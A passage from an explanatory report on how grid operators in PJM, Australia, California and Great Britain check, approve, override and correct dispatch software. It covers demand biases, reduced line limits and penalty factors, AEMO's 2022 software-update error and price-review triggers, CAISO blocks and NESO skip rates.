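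Dispatchers also check whether the outputs make sense. Baizman describes this as a matter of experience and gives no numerical thresholds. Red flags include unusually high or low values, data alarms, and strange prices, which may come from bad inputs. Dispatchers look at total generation and the binding constraints to see whether the right generators are moving. In 2019 the software took up to two minutes to solve and display the three cases. With an approval about every five minutes, that left roughly three minutes for checking.

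Choosing among three cases protects against errors in the demand forecast. It protects much less against errors in the grid model, such as the wrong line statuses of 2003, because all three cases start from the same estimated state and use the same line limits. To catch such an error, the dispatcher would have to notice something odd and approve none of the cases.

PJM published these figures for the real-time cases that dispatchers approved in May 2020:

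| Scenario | Approved cases | Share | Average bias (MW) | Range of bias (MW) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base) | 4,831 | 51% | −186 | −2,500 to +1,500 |
| 1 | 2,439 | 26% | −691 | −2,600 to +1,200 |
| 2 | 2,146 | 23% | +325 | −1,500 to +2,000 |
| All | 9,416 | 100% | −200 | −2,600 to +2,000 |

The averages suggest that scenario 1 was the minus case and scenario 2 the plus case. May has 8,928 five-minute intervals, so dispatchers approved slightly more than one case per interval. They passed over the base case almost half the time, which suggests they were not just accepting a default. But the figures don't show whether their choices kept the grid in better balance than the base case would have. To find out, PJM would have to compare the control error after each approval with an estimate of the error under the cases the dispatcher rejected.

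A bias in the two-hour program has longer-lasting effects than one in the real-time program. A dispatcher can correct a poor real-time bias at the next approval. A large positive bias in the two-hour program, however, will probably lead it to recommend starting combustion turbines, which by default must run for at least two hours. An unneeded turbine may stay on for the rest of the afternoon. In May 2020 the average bias was +207 MW in the two-hour program and −200 MW in the real-time program. Dispatchers seem to have tended to make too many generators available and then reduce their output closer to the time.

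### What dispatchers approve now

A person still decides whether to approve a solution. Under the April 2025 edition of PJM's energy market manual, the real-time program solves each case for several bias values the dispatcher enters. Generators must follow the new instructions once PJM approves a solution. PJM's *Executive Summary Manual Changes* (2026) for June lists no changes to these rules, nor do PJM's summaries for July and October.

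Smith and Kimmel report that dispatchers approved "shortage cases", solutions in which reserves fall below the required level, eight times in June 2026. Five of these approvals came in a row on the evening of 29 June, when solar output fell faster than steam plants could increase theirs and a transmission constraint severely restricted power flows. On 17 June dispatchers approved one after an unexpected loss of generation and recovered before they had to approve a second. PJM kept its control error within NERC's limits more than 99 per cent of the time in every month of 2025 and the first half of 2026. That is a good record, though it is partly due to forecasts and automatic control.

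The choice of case now also determines prices. *Five Minute Dispatch and Pricing* (Monitoring Analytics, 2019) reported that PJM then used only some of the approved cases to calculate prices. Under the current manual, the pricing program uses the latest approved case for the same five-minute target.

Dispatchers sometimes approve no solution because the software has failed, an input is wrong or a generator has just tripped. *Real-time Dispatch*, a section of PJM's tariff in a version from January 2022, requires PJM to approve a solution for every five-minute target unless a software failure or another operational reason prevents it. Otherwise, either the last approved solution stays in force or PJM dispatches the grid by hand. Prices also carry over from the last approved case. After a longer gap, the software starts from each generator's latest estimated output, since an old instruction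 may be out of date.

If the dispatcher misses an approval, the old instructions therefore stay in effect and no unchecked solution goes out. The old instructions are a reasonable fallback for a few minutes, while automatic control absorbs small changes in demand. They become less suitable as demand moves away from the level they were computed for, as it does during a steep evening rise.

### Line limits below the rating

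PJM spreads a demand bias over its whole region. If demand around one city is 500 MW higher than expected, a bias of 500 MW adds a little demand everywhere, so the computed flow on the lines into that city is still too low. For problems on a particular line, dispatchers can adjust the control percentage, the share of the line's limit that the dispatch software may use. Monitoring Analytics' August presentation, *Market Monitor Report* (2026), gives the typical reduction as 5 per cent.

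In the three-node example, a 5 per cent reduction lowers the emergency limit from 120 to 114 MW. The cheap generator at A can then supply only 114 MW, and the expensive one at C has to produce 36 MW instead of 30. This raises the cost of the dispatch from $5,100 to $5,220 an hour. For the extra $120, the operator gets 6 MW of room for error. If the generator at A produces 4 MW more than its instruction, a failure of line A-C would put 118 MW on the other path, which is still within the real rating of 120 MW.

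The cost can be much higher when no generator is available to bring the flow below the reduced limit. The software then breaks the limit and pays a penalty, which PJM calls a transmission constraint penalty factor. In real time the default is $2,000 per megawatt-hour. It is the most that the software will spend to take one megawatt off the line. PJM's manual calculates the cost of relief from a generator as

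cost per megawatt of relief = (generator's offer − system energy price) / distribution factor

Suppose a generator's power is offered at $150 when the system price is $50, and each megawatt it produces reduces the flow on the line by 0.05 MW. Relief from this generator costs 100 / 0.05 = $2,000 per megawatt, which equals the default penalty. The software would allow an overload rather than use a more expensive or less effective generator. When PJM needs such a generator, it can raise the penalty for a particular line, typically to 25 per cent above the cost of relief. It can also lower the penalty to keep a costly generator that provides little relief from setting the price.

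When the software breaks a limit, the penalty enters the price of power. The price at each node is the cost of serving one more megawatt there. Suppose the generator at C can produce at most 33 MW:

| | Limit of 120 MW | Limit of 114 MW |
|---|---|---|
| Output at A | 120 MW | 117 MW |
| Output at C | 30 MW | 33 MW |
| Flow on the other path if A-C fails | 120 MW | 117 MW |
| Cost of production | $5,100 an hour | $5,160 an hour |
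| Price at C | $50 | $2,030 |

With the lower limit, one more megawatt at C has to come from A, which costs $30 and adds a megawatt to the violation, at a penalty of $2,000. The price at C is therefore $2,030. The simulated flow of 117 MW is within the real rating of 120 MW, and production costs only $60 an hour more, but customers now pay $304,500 an hour for their 150 MW, up from $7,500. About three-quarters of that payment is congestion revenue, the difference between what customers pay and what generators receive, which PJM passes on to holders of transmission rights.

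### The market monitor's objection

Monitoring Analytics has objected to discretionary reductions since 2015, and its annual report for 2025 lists penalty factors among "arbitrary mechanisms for raising prices". Penalties have made up a growing share of the real-time price since 2023. The table draws on the August presentation, the 2025 report, and Monitoring Analytics' *2023 State of the Market Report* (2024) and *2024 Annual State of the Market Report for PJM* (2025). The penalty figure for 2025 is the 2024 figure plus the reported increase.

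| Period | Penalties in the price ($/MWh) | Average price ($/MWh) | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 4.63 | 80.14 | 6% |
| 2023 | 1.62 | 31.08 | 5% |
| 2024 | 3.01 | 33.74 | 9% |
| 2025 | 5.65 | 50.73 | 11% |
| January–June 2026 | 14.75 | 72.54 | 20% |

Penalties had added $5.32 in the first half of 2025, so their contribution grew by $9.43 in a year. That was the largest contribution to the rise in prices, ahead of fuel. Severe winter storm Fern hit in late January 2026, so the figure for the first half of 2026 may overstate the full-year level.

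The monitor judges that when PJM applies penalties based on a reduced limit, it does so incorrectly about 94 per cent of the time. The presentation does not explain how this figure was calculated. It probably means that in those cases the flow was within the line's actual rating, as in the example above.

The monitor counts one violation for each constraint that is over its limit in a five-minute interval. On 500-kilovolt lines, violations rose from 1,865 in the first half of 2025 to 8,920 in the first half of 2026, mostly during the storm, and PJM had reduced the limit in 95 per cent of the 2026 cases. On 230-kilovolt lines, they rose from 2,312 to 6,403, and 74 per cent of the 2026 cases involved a reduced limit. Some of the 230-kilovolt violations occurred on 26 May, when lines in Virginia's "Data Center Alley" were over their limits for several hours.

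The monitor also multiplies the penalty part of the price by total demand to get its contribution to cost, which its table shows rising from $2.1 billion in the first half of 2025 to $6.0 billion in the first half of 2026. (An accompanying bullet presents the $3.9 billion increase as the total.) Ending the practice would save customers much less than $6.0 billion, because that sum includes penalties for flows that exceeded the full limit, and without a penalty the price would still include the cost of moving generators. Customers also buy most of their power a day ahead. From January to July 2026, day-ahead energy cost $37.4 billion and real-time balancing cost $1.0 billion. Real-time penalties affect day-ahead costs only when traders expect them.

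### How large the margin should be

PJM (2025) defended the practice in its response to the monitor's annual report for 2024. It argues that its dispatchers lower control percentages to get flows back within limits in the time that NERC's standards and its own procedures allow. It says that generators respond late or not enough, trade with neighbours departs from schedule, solar and wind output changes quickly, and demand loads particular lines unexpectedly. PJM also stresses that it doesn't change the ratings, which belong to the lines' owners.

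These problems are real. PJM's solar output peaked at 12,000 MW in April 2025, up from a record of less than 4,000 MW at the start of 2023. When PJM called on reserves on 1 March 2026, generators delivered 71 per cent of what it had assigned to them. That was an emergency call, not an ordinary dispatch instruction, but the shortfall supports the complaint about slow response. None of this explains why the usual margin is 5 per cent rather than another figure.

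PJM could work out a margin from its own records. Write R for the line's limit, m for the margin as a fraction of it, and e for the amount by which the flow turns out higher than the software planned. If the software loads the line right up to its reduced limit, the flow exceeds the full limit whenever e is greater than mR. PJM would look for the smallest m that satisfies

P(e > mR) ≤ α

where α is the share of intervals in which it is willing to exceed the full limit. For a limit that applies after a contingency, the relevant flow is the simulated one.

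In the three-node example, the 5 per cent margin, mR, is 6 MW. If the errors are normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of 3 MW, the flow would exceed 120 MW in about 2.3 per cent of intervals. If the standard deviation were 1 MW, a 2 MW margin would give the same protection. If it were 6 MW, the flow would exceed 120 MW in about 16 per cent of intervals, even with the 5 per cent margin. Errors are probably larger on a line near big solar farms than on one near a nuclear plant with steady output, so one standard percentage is unlikely to suit both.

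The choice of α depends on how long an overload lasts and what the line can withstand. The monitor wants PJM to analyze both before it lowers limits, using ratings that vary with how long the flow lasts and "dynamic" ratings that follow conditions in real time. An overload that disappears at the next dispatch may be harmless if the line can carry the extra power for an hour.

PJM would also need to know whether a lower limit makes any generator change its output. According to the monitor, penalty prices arise when no generation is left to relieve the constraint. A lower limit then raises the price without reducing the flow. But a limit that binds earlier can give slow generators more time to respond, which is what PJM means by "timely redispatch". Comparing the dispatch instructions under full and reduced limits would show how often each happens.

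PJM objects that the monitor's estimate uses a counterfactual calculation instead of rerunning the actual dispatch cases. It argues that even a rerun would miss how generators would have responded to different instructions, and how those responses would have changed the next case. This is a fair objection to any study of single intervals. A simulation that carries each response forward would partly answer it. A trial would answer it better. PJM could alternate between a 2 and a 5 per cent margin on selected lines, on randomly chosen days, and compare the overloads and costs.

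The penalty for violating the safety margin is a separate decision from the margin's size. In the day-ahead market, PJM already uses a penalty of $30,000 to compute the dispatch and one of $2,000 to set prices. In real time it uses the same penalty for both, so a dispatcher who lowers a line's limit to gain a few megawatts of safety margin may also add $2,000 to the price of power behind that line.

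## Australia: automatic dispatch with review afterwards

The Australian Energy Market Operator (AEMO) is the system operator for the National Electricity Market, which covers Queensland, New South Wales, Victoria, South Australia and Tasmania. It computes new outputs for generators every five minutes, as PJM does, but its software sends them out without waiting for a dispatcher to choose a solution. Dispatchers can change the limits for the next run, and an automated test checks results that have already been sent for signs of bad inputs. On 10 August 2022 a faulty software update produced wrong limits in thirteen consecutive runs, and the system sent all thirteen sets of instructions to generators.

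### Two sides of a constraint

AEMO uses the National Electricity Market Dispatch Engine, a linear programme, to buy energy and frequency reserves together. The grid's frequency is 50 hertz when supply matches demand. It falls when a generator fails and rises when a large customer disconnects, so AEMO pays for "raise" reserves that can add power and "lower" reserves that can remove it. Fast reserves act within 6 seconds and slow reserves within 60.

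PJM creates many of its line constraints from the latest contingency analysis. AEMO's *Dispatch procedure* (2024) relies more on constraints that engineers prepare in advance, with one set for normal conditions and others for routine outages. Each constraint has the form

Σᵢ aᵢxᵢ ≤ b (or ≥ b)

The left side contains the quantities xᵢ that the engine can change, such as generators' outputs, each multiplied by a fixed number aᵢ. The right side, b, contains what the engine cannot change, such as the reserve needed to cover a contingency. Software recalculates b for every run. Some parts of b occur in many constraints, so AEMO stores them as shared formulas. According to AEMO's *Scheduling Error Report* (2022) on the August error, every constraint has default values to use if data are missing.

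A default value can make a constraint too strict or too loose. Wind and solar farms in far north Queensland, for example, need enough synchronous generators (machines that spin in step with the grid) to keep the voltage stable. Each farm's constraint uses a count of how many are running. The default count is zero, so if the data disappear, the farm has to reduce its output even if all the generators are running.

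Engineers also have some choice about which side of a constraint a quantity goes on. Suppose the largest contingency is the loss of a generator producing 700 MW, and reserve R must cover all of it. The constraint can be written as R ≥ 700, with the 700 MW on the right. If the generator's output x goes on the left instead, the constraint becomes R − x ≥ 0, and the engine can reduce the generator to 650 MW when 50 MW of reserve would cost more than replacing 50 MW of the generator's output. AEMO was already doing this when AEMC's *Improving contingency FCAS arrangements* (2026), a decision by the commission that makes the market's rules, made it a formal obligation in August 2026.

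### What goes out without approval

AEMO issues instructions electronically and, where possible, also sends them through the automatic control system, which moves each generator gradually to its target. The rules for issuing instructions in AEMO's procedure contain no approval step.

Software even makes a correction similar to the demand bias that PJM's dispatchers enter by hand. It adds up how far the generators in a region fell short of their targets and averages the last six totals, giving recent ones more weight:

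correction = (6e₁ + 5e₂ + 4e₃ + 3e₄ + 2e₅ + e₆) / 21

Here e₁ is the latest shortfall and e₆ the oldest. If generators fell 40 MW short in the latest interval and 20 MW short in each of the previous five, the correction adds about 26 MW to the region's demand forecast. The correction can't exceed 50 MW in Queensland, New South Wales or Victoria, or 25 MW in the other two regions. The software also sets the correction to zero when it would push the frequency further from normal. These caps limit the damage a bad measurement can do, but they also stop the correction from making up for a large error.

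A dispatcher who distrusts a result can change the constraints for later runs. The dispatcher can block a constraint, which removes it from the calculation until someone unblocks it, or use a "quick constraint" to type in a limit for a generator, an interconnector (a link between regions) or a reserve. Another tool builds constraints from overloads found by contingency analysis. Dispatchers can also replace suspect measurements with estimates.

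Dispatchers have less freedom to loosen limits than to tighten them. They may remove an overly restrictive constraint only if it protects equipment from overheating. They must leave voltage and stability constraints in place because the control room lacks the tools to work out how far those limits can safely move. This rule is sensible when the constraints are correct, but it also keeps incorrect voltage and stability constraints in force.

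### Reviewing prices after dispatch

AEMO's main automated check looks for "manifestly incorrect inputs". These can be measurements, demand forecasts, constraints or the setup of the software itself. AEMO's *Automated procedures for identifying intervals subject to review* (2023) gives a price condition and a flow condition. For a region's price p in interval t, the price condition is equivalent to

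| pₜ − pₜ₋₁ | > Y × max( X, min( |pₜ|, |pₜ₋₁| ) )

X is $20 per megawatt-hour and Y is 3, or 4 in Tasmania. (Amounts in this section are in Australian dollars.) A rise from $50 to $210 meets the condition, because the change of $160 exceeds three times $50. The flow condition is

| Fₜ − Fₜ₋₁ | > Z

where F is the planned flow on an interconnector and Z is between 100 and 500 MW, depending on the link and the direction. Unless a region is cut off from the others, the software flags an interval only if both conditions hold for the same region. This avoids a flag for every ordinary price spike.

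Once an interval is flagged, staff have 30 minutes to decide whether an input was wrong. If they reject the prices, AEMO replaces them with the prices from the last interval not under review. If nobody decides in time, the original prices stand. AEMO has already sent the new instructions by this point, so the review can change only the prices, whereas a missed decision at PJM leaves the old instructions in force. Generators may have carried out several more sets of instructions by the time AEMO staff decide.

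When the dispatch engine breaks a constraint and a price reaches the market's cap or floor, it solves the problem again with the broken constraints relaxed. The second run is used only to set prices, and generators still receive the targets from the first run.

### Screening inputs before the run

AEMO also operates Western Australia's separate grid, where it planned to catch bad data earlier. Under its draft *WEM Procedure* (2023), AEMO will check for missing or suspect data before each run and substitute another source. If it can't find a substitute for data the engine needs, it will not run the engine. The draft rules out further automated monitoring afterwards because AEMO says it found no later check that would add to this screening. If wrong data get through and change a price by more than 10 per cent, AEMO declares the interval "affected".

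This approach can stop a bad instruction before it goes out if the screening detects the error. In September 2024, the screening missed an error for almost six days. AEMO's *Affected Dispatch Interval Report* (2024) describes a fault that froze the estimate of rooftop solar output at 1,906.3 MW from 13:20 on 18 September to 08:50 on 24 September. The engine uses this estimate mainly to calculate how much raise reserve the grid needs. AEMO found manifestly wrong prices in 992 of the 1,675 intervals in that period.

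The frozen figure was plausible in the early afternoon, so a check on its size alone would have passed it then. But a check for values that had stopped changing, or for rooftop solar output after sunset, could have caught the fault within hours. AEMO has since given the control room a better view of this input. It later proposed *AEPC_2025_07 Identification of Affected Dispatch Intervals* (2025), an amendment to the procedure that sets out when it must use a replacement schedule.

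### An update that should have changed nothing

In early 2022 a calculation that AEMO runs offline for the Australian Energy Regulator failed to solve. AEMO concluded that live dispatch could fail the same way and developed an update to prevent very long solution times. It classed the update as "non-functional", meaning that inputs, calculations and results would stay the same. AEMO told the market there would be "no external visibility of this upgrade", in a notice reproduced in *Market volatility on Wednesday 10th August 2022 (incl FCAS prices going haywire)* (2022), an article on WattClarity, a site that follows the Australian market.

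AEMO installed the update at 11:30 on 10 August. From then on, if a constraint contained more than one shared formula, the engine evaluated only the first and used default values for the others. In AEMO's example, the constraint sets the fast lower reserve needed in case a potline, a row of smelting cells, stops at Boyne Island in Queensland. Its right side is

b = largest potline load + mainland load relief + 4 × Tasmanian load relief

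Load relief is the change in customers' demand that a change in frequency causes by itself. The Tasmanian term is normally almost zero, so multiplying it by four makes no practical difference. But it was the second shared formula in this constraint, and its default value was 1,100:

4 × 1,100 = 4,400 MW

The other terms brought the requirement to more than 4,500 MW. Several reserve constraints had the same problem. The engine bought almost five times the usual amount of fast and slow reserves and still fell short. Prices for these reserves reached the cap of $15,500 in every region.

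In north Queensland, the default count of zero made it look as if synchronous generators were out of service, and other defaults indicated that a transmission line was out. The resulting constraints held back about 1,000 MW of generation. Some owners of wind and solar farms also reduced their output through new bids, citing the reserve prices. Altogether, solar output fell by 1,750 MW and wind output by almost 2,000 MW. Hydro and gas plants replaced most of the lost output.

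The automatic reruns did not help much, because they used the same faulty engine. They classed seven of the thirteen intervals as "resolved", but many of the resulting prices were still far too high, as figures published by the Dispute Resolution Panel's *Application for compensation in relation to the scheduling error* (2023) show:

| Interval and region | Original price | After automatic rerun | Final price, old software |
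|---|---|---|---|
| 11:35, Tasmania | $15,500 | $13,248 | $233 |
| 11:50, Victoria | $5,001 | $5,001 | $426 |
| 11:50, South Australia | $5,140 | $5,140 | $468 |
| 12:10, Tasmania | $15,500 | $15,500 | $73 |

The test for manifestly incorrect inputs did not trigger. At 11:50 the price in New South Wales went from $160 to −$49, a change of $209, which met the price condition because it was more than three times $49, but the flows evidently changed too little to trigger the test. At that time the test did not cover reserves, and AEMO could use its own judgement to put an interval under review only if the test had already flagged the previous interval.

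AEMO considered the update harmless and had not announced it widely inside the organisation, so dispatchers had to find the cause themselves. Staff took about 40 minutes to identify software as the probable cause and connect it with the update. They then restored the old version, which took effect from the 12:40 interval. At 13:11, AEMO told the market what had happened.

### How the error passed testing

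AEMO had tested the update itself, had an outside certifier check it, and run it on a "pre-production" system that imitates live operation. The certifier can check the mathematics against the market rules or the software against the mathematics. Because the update was not supposed to change the mathematics, the certifier checked only the software against the mathematics, and none of its test cases contained a constraint with several shared formulas. The pre-production tests, which began in March, focused on solution times.

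A "non-functional" update should change no results, so a more suitable test would have been for AEMO to run the old and new versions on the same inputs and treat any unexplained difference as a fault. A single day supplies 288 dispatch runs, and comparing the right side of every constraint would have exposed this error as soon as one of the affected constraints appeared in a run. AEMO made essentially this comparison afterwards, when it reran the thirteen intervals with the old version to correct the prices.

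AEMO's recommendations included adding test cases with the affected kind of constraint, telling more of its staff about software changes, and having technical and business staff on standby when an update goes live. The new test cases should catch a repeat of this fault, but the standby staff may be more valuable because they would more quickly find the cause of faults that nobody has thought to test for.

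### Whether the grid was at risk

AEMO's report states that there were "no threats to system security". This is a reasonable conclusion because the defaults exaggerated the need for reserves and understated the support available to wind and solar farms. As a result, the engine bought too much reserve and limited the farms too tightly. The reserve constraints it broke were based on a requirement that did not exist. The grid could probably have survived the loss of a potline at least as well as on a normal day.

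But the report gives no frequency readings or contingency results from that hour to support the statement. The false constraints also moved a lot of generation between power stations at short notice, which changed the flows between regions. A false constraint with a high penalty can take priority over a real one with a lower penalty, and a real violation is harder to spot among many false ones. Extra reserve alone doesn't prove that the grid was secure, though none of this shows that it came close to failure.

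The defaults happened to make the error cautious and obvious. If the missing term had taken a value of −1,100 instead, the requirement would have fallen far below zero, and this constraint would have required no reserve. The engine could have satisfied it easily, so there would have been no broken constraint or price at the cap to alert anyone. Dispatchers might not have discovered the shortage until a large customer disconnected and the frequency rose.

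AEMO estimated that this caution would have added about $200 million in reserve and energy costs if the original prices had stood. Replacing the prices avoided most of that cost, but the output that the wind and solar farms had not produced was still lost. A default of 1,100, multiplied by four, was also too high to be useful because the market could not supply that much reserve. AEMO has since changed its defaults to "reasonable worst-case values", which should still err towards safety but require only as much reserve as the grid can provide.

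### Compensation

Two days later AEMO declared a "scheduling error", the formal term for a failure to follow the dispatch process. The declaration allowed generators to claim compensation. In May 2023 an independent Dispute Resolution Panel awarded $228,286.84 to ten companies, nearly half of it to Hydro-Electric Corporation in Tasmania. The Australian Energy Regulator published the panel's determination.

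The panel paid generators for the energy that the old software would have dispatched, at the corrected price minus the running costs they had saved. It accepted AEMO's decision to correct prices in all thirteen intervals, although the rules did not provide for changing prices that the automatic reruns had already resolved. Using the original prices would have made the awards considerably larger.

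The award is small partly because much of the lost generation was in Queensland, where power was worth very little. The corrected Queensland price was negative in eight of the thirteen intervals and averaged about $2. One Queensland generator withdrew its claim after the panel pointed out that being held back had saved it money overall. The award is a poor measure of the size of the risk, because the panel had no reason to value the chance of a blackout.

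### A trigger for reserves

AEMO had begun considering a check on reserves before August, after an error in Tasmania on 6 April 2022. It consulted on the idea in its *Automated procedures for identifying FCAS pricing errors consultation paper* (2023) and published its decision on 5 July 2023 (AEMO, 2023). Since 13 December 2023, the test has also flagged any interval in which the requirement for any reserve in any region exceeds a threshold, originally 500 MW. This would have caught the requirement of more than 4,500 MW in the first faulty interval. But the remedy is still a new price, and AEMO had acknowledged in 2022 that, even with such a trigger, faulty dispatch would continue until staff corrected the software.

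The threshold later proved too low. During line outages in northern New South Wales in March and April 2026, the largest contingency was the loss of an interconnector, and the links concerned regularly carried more than 800 MW, so requirements above 500 MW were correct. By 7 April the software had sent 6,650 automated notices that year, according to AEMO's *Amendment of FCAS Thresholds in Automated Procedures Expedited Consultation* (2026). AEMO raised the threshold to 1,000 MW on 28 April.

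With so many false alarms, staff and traders would soon have learned to ignore the notices. But the higher threshold can miss smaller errors. AEMO's *Scheduling Error Report* (2022) on the April 2022 incident records 1,056.7 MW of one reserve, only just above the new threshold. The trigger also reacts only to requirements that are too high, so it would miss those that are too low, which are more dangerous.

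A relative test could address both problems. AEMO could calculate the largest contingency separately and flag any requirement that is, say, more than 30 per cent above or below the amount needed to cover it. If covering the loss of an interconnector took 800 MW, a requirement of 800 MW would pass, but 4,500 MW or 100 MW would be flagged. AEMO's wider review, *Amendment of Trigger Thresholds in Automated Procedures Consultation* (2026), covered all the thresholds and proposed temporary ones for abnormal conditions, with a final report due in September 2026. Temporary thresholds would at least let AEMO avoid false alarms during an outage without weakening the test for the rest of the year.

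### Errors since 2022

The August 2022 error was number 43 on AEMO's list of scheduling errors. An error in August 2025 was number 73, according to WattClarity's *AEMO incident report released, on Frequency Spike due to Self-Forecast Vendor glitch* (2025). If the numbers are consecutive, AEMO declared about thirty more errors in three years. Some lasted much longer than the 65 minutes of the August 2022 error. One ran from 24 January to 7 March 2024, according to O'Neil's *Missing megawatts and phantom generation*. Errors that don't send prices to the cap are probably harder to notice.

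Many Australian wind and solar farms supply their own forecasts of how much they can produce. In the error of 19 August 2025, a fault at one forecasting company sent AEMO forecasts of 0 MW for many farms at once, and the engine set their targets to zero. WattClarity's *AEMO declares Scheduling Error* explains that the farms kept producing because no cap on their output was in force. Without a cap, a farm may produce whatever the wind or sun allows. The engine had not counted this power, so the grid had too much supply.

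The frequency left its normal band at 11:52 and peaked at 50.21 hertz at 12:06, according to AEMO's account in WattClarity (2025). The company then withdrew the faulty forecasts, and AEMO's own forecasts replaced them. Correcting prices afterwards could not have prevented the rise in frequency, but screening the forecasts beforehand probably could have, because farms that were generating power had forecast that they would have none available minutes later. AEMO could compare each forecast with the farm's present output before the dispatch run and switch to its own forecast when the two are far apart.

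## California and Great Britain: how often operators override the software

PJM's dispatchers approve each solution before it goes out, while AEMO's software sends its results without approval. Neither arrangement shows how often people overrule the software. The California Independent System Operator (CAISO) and Britain's National Energy System Operator (NESO) both publish figures that help answer this. CAISO counts deliberate acts, such as blocking an instruction. NESO measures the amount of cheaper energy its control room passed over, which is a less reliable guide to human judgement because some of that energy is passed over because of software.

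### California: blocking what the software computed

CAISO's software decides which generators should start, stop or change configuration, and it computes their outputs every five minutes. Dispatchers can block a single start or stop. They also review the five-minute results before release and can block all the instructions and prices for an interval. The software automatically blocks a solution when the results cross preset thresholds, for example if demand appears to halve in one interval. AEMO had no such step when its faulty update went live in August 2022.

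CAISO's *2025 Annual Report on Market Issues and Performance* (2026), written by the operator's market monitoring department, gives three kinds of reason for blocking an instruction. A faulty measurement may lead the software to start or stop the wrong unit. The model may leave out some of a unit's operating characteristics, as it does for pumped storage. Or something may go wrong in the information systems that feed the market.

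Whole-interval blocks are rare. The monitor's chart shows fewer than 90 in every quarter from 2023 to 2025, out of about 26,000 intervals per quarter, although the 2025 total was about a third higher than in 2024. Blocked starts, stops and configuration changes averaged fewer than 30 a day and rose by 12 per cent. In 63 per cent of these cases, the dispatcher stopped the software from shutting a unit down. Dispatchers were probably being cautious, since keeping an unneeded unit running costs some money, but restarting a unit that turns out to be needed may take hours. The software may also be poor at deciding when to shut units down, and the report does not classify the blocks by reason.

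The monitor also warns that a miscalculation may have inflated the figures for blocked starts and stops in earlier editions, so comparing newer figures with them could show a false decline. Counts of blocked instructions also exclude software runs that produced no instructions. CAISO's *Market Software Metrics* (2026) lists 27 market disruptions in March 2026, up from 20 in February. Three occurred on the day CAISO installed a software patch.

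### Exceptional dispatch

When dispatchers expect the market's solution to miss a reliability problem, they can order a unit to start, stay on or change its output. CAISO calls this exceptional dispatch. Energy from these orders equalled 0.41 per cent of demand in 2025, up from 0.34 per cent in 2024.

| Energy from exceptional dispatch, 2025 | Share | Prominent reason or source |
|---|---|---|
| Units ordered to run at their minimum output | 59% | Voltage support |
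| Output above the minimum, offered below the market price | 28% | The SunZia wind farms, over 60% of this energy in the fourth quarter |
| Output above the minimum, priced above the market | 13% | Testing of new units |

The voltage orders fill a gap in the day-ahead market model, which does not directly include that need.

The expensive energy in the bottom row more than doubled in 2025, largely because of new plants that were still in testing and had not yet submitted bids, rather than because operators trusted the software less. The monitor puts the extra cost of all exceptional dispatch in 2025 at $8.4 million, slightly less than in 2024.

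Engineers can also reduce the number of recorded overrides by writing a recurring need into the software. CAISO added a constraint that keeps a minimum amount of generating capacity running in certain areas. Dispatchers had previously met this need partly through exceptional dispatch. The recorded number falls even though the same power stations may run as before.

### Adding to the demand forecast

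CAISO's dispatchers also adjust the demand figure the software uses, as PJM's do with their bias. In 2025, they added an average of about 1,400 MW in the fifteen-minute market for the hour ending at 7 p.m., when solar output is fading, but only 430 MW in the five-minute market.

Most of the difference between the two figures is probably a safety margin, since they should be closer together if dispatchers were only correcting forecast errors. The inflated demand makes the software bring on more generation. Dispatchers then remove most of the added demand nearer the time, which leaves spare capacity that can ramp up. The monitor names this as one purpose of the adjustments and says they contribute to higher prices in the fifteen-minute market. It also calls CAISO an outlier among the western grids that share its real-time market. In most of the others, the five-minute adjustments are larger.

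The software already buys ramping capacity to cover uncertainty in demand, wind and solar output. The fifteen-minute price of upward ramping capacity rose above zero anywhere among the grids that passed a test of their own resources in only 0.4 per cent of intervals. By the software's calculations, then, this capacity was almost never scarce, yet dispatchers added a large margin on a typical evening. Either the software underestimates the risk or the dispatchers add more capacity than they need. CAISO could find out which by checking how much of the extra capacity the five-minute market later used.

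Some adjustments clearly follow events. Operators made midday additions of 2,500 MW or more mainly on 14 and 15 March, when solar output was unusually low. The evening average looks more like a standing practice, although it was about 400 MW lower in 2025 than in the two years before, while the largest average morning addition rose from 70 to 770 MW.

### Great Britain: what counts as a skip

British power stations and batteries mostly plan their own output. NESO then adjusts the total through the Balancing Mechanism, a market in which owners state a price for producing more (an offer) or for producing less or consuming more (a bid). A skip occurs when the control room accepts an offer or bid although a cheaper alternative was available.

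The skip rate is a ratio of energy volumes:

skip rate = skipped volume / in-merit volume

In-merit volume is what NESO would have used if it had followed price order. Suppose NESO needs 100 MW for half an hour. A battery offers 60 MW at £80 per megawatt-hour, and a gas plant offers 100 MW at £100. Following price order, NESO would take 60 MW from the battery and 40 MW from the gas plant. If the engineer takes all 100 MW from the gas plant, the skip rate is 60 per cent overall and 100 per cent for the battery.

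The skip rate depends heavily on what NESO excludes before dividing. NESO's *Skip rates* page describes a method, first developed by the consultancy LCP Delta, that removes in stages energy that the control room could not reach in time, energy that would make an overloaded part of the grid worse, actions taken for system reasons, and units that need more than half an hour's notice. The usual figure comes from stage 5, after all these exclusions, and compares skips only with actions taken to balance energy. A second measure divides the same skips by all actions, including those taken for system reasons. If NESO in the example had also bought 200 MW to relieve a constraint, the second measure would be 20 per cent.

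NESO (2026) gives these stage 5 rates for energy balancing, with bids and offers combined:

| | July 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All technologies | 42% | 39% |
| Batteries | 44% | 44% |
| Combined-cycle gas plants | 38% | 26% |
| Pumped storage | 77% | 49% |

The overall rate had been lower in spring, at 30 per cent according to NESO's *May 2026 Monthly Reported Metrics Incentives Report* (2026). The average for January to June was 31 per cent, against a target of 30. NESO links the summer rise to low or negative prices and changing conditions. Engineers may have committed slower plants early and held batteries back for flexibility, then found they didn't need the batteries.

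The rate for batteries stayed flat while their in-merit volume rose from 138 to 374 GWh. Skipped volume rose from 61 to 166 GWh and the in-merit energy that NESO used rose from 77 to 208 GWh, so both nearly tripled. A battery owner could cite these figures to complain about skipped energy, and NESO could cite them to show that it was using batteries more.

*ME BESS GB* (2026), by the market analysts Modo Energy, reports that NESO took only 5 per cent of in-merit battery offers in August 2026. By NESO's method, the control room skipped 45 per cent of them in July, implying that it took over half. One month's difference is unlikely to explain the gap, so the two figures probably exclude different volumes. Modo Energy's *Battery skip rates in the Balancing Mechanism are worsening in 2026* (2026) reports that batteries offered more than twice as much energy as in the previous summer, but NESO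 took almost the same amount as it had then. This comparison covers only offers, whereas bids made up 263 of the 374 GWh in NESO's July figure.

### Sending instructions in bulk

NESO introduced its Open Balancing Platform in December 2023. The platform calculates instructions for batteries and small units, and an engineer can send hundreds of these instructions with one command. Between the last quarter of 2023 and the first quarter of 2025, the daily volume dispatched from batteries rose by 425 per cent and the number of instructions by 1,347 per cent. The average instruction therefore moved about a third as much energy as before.

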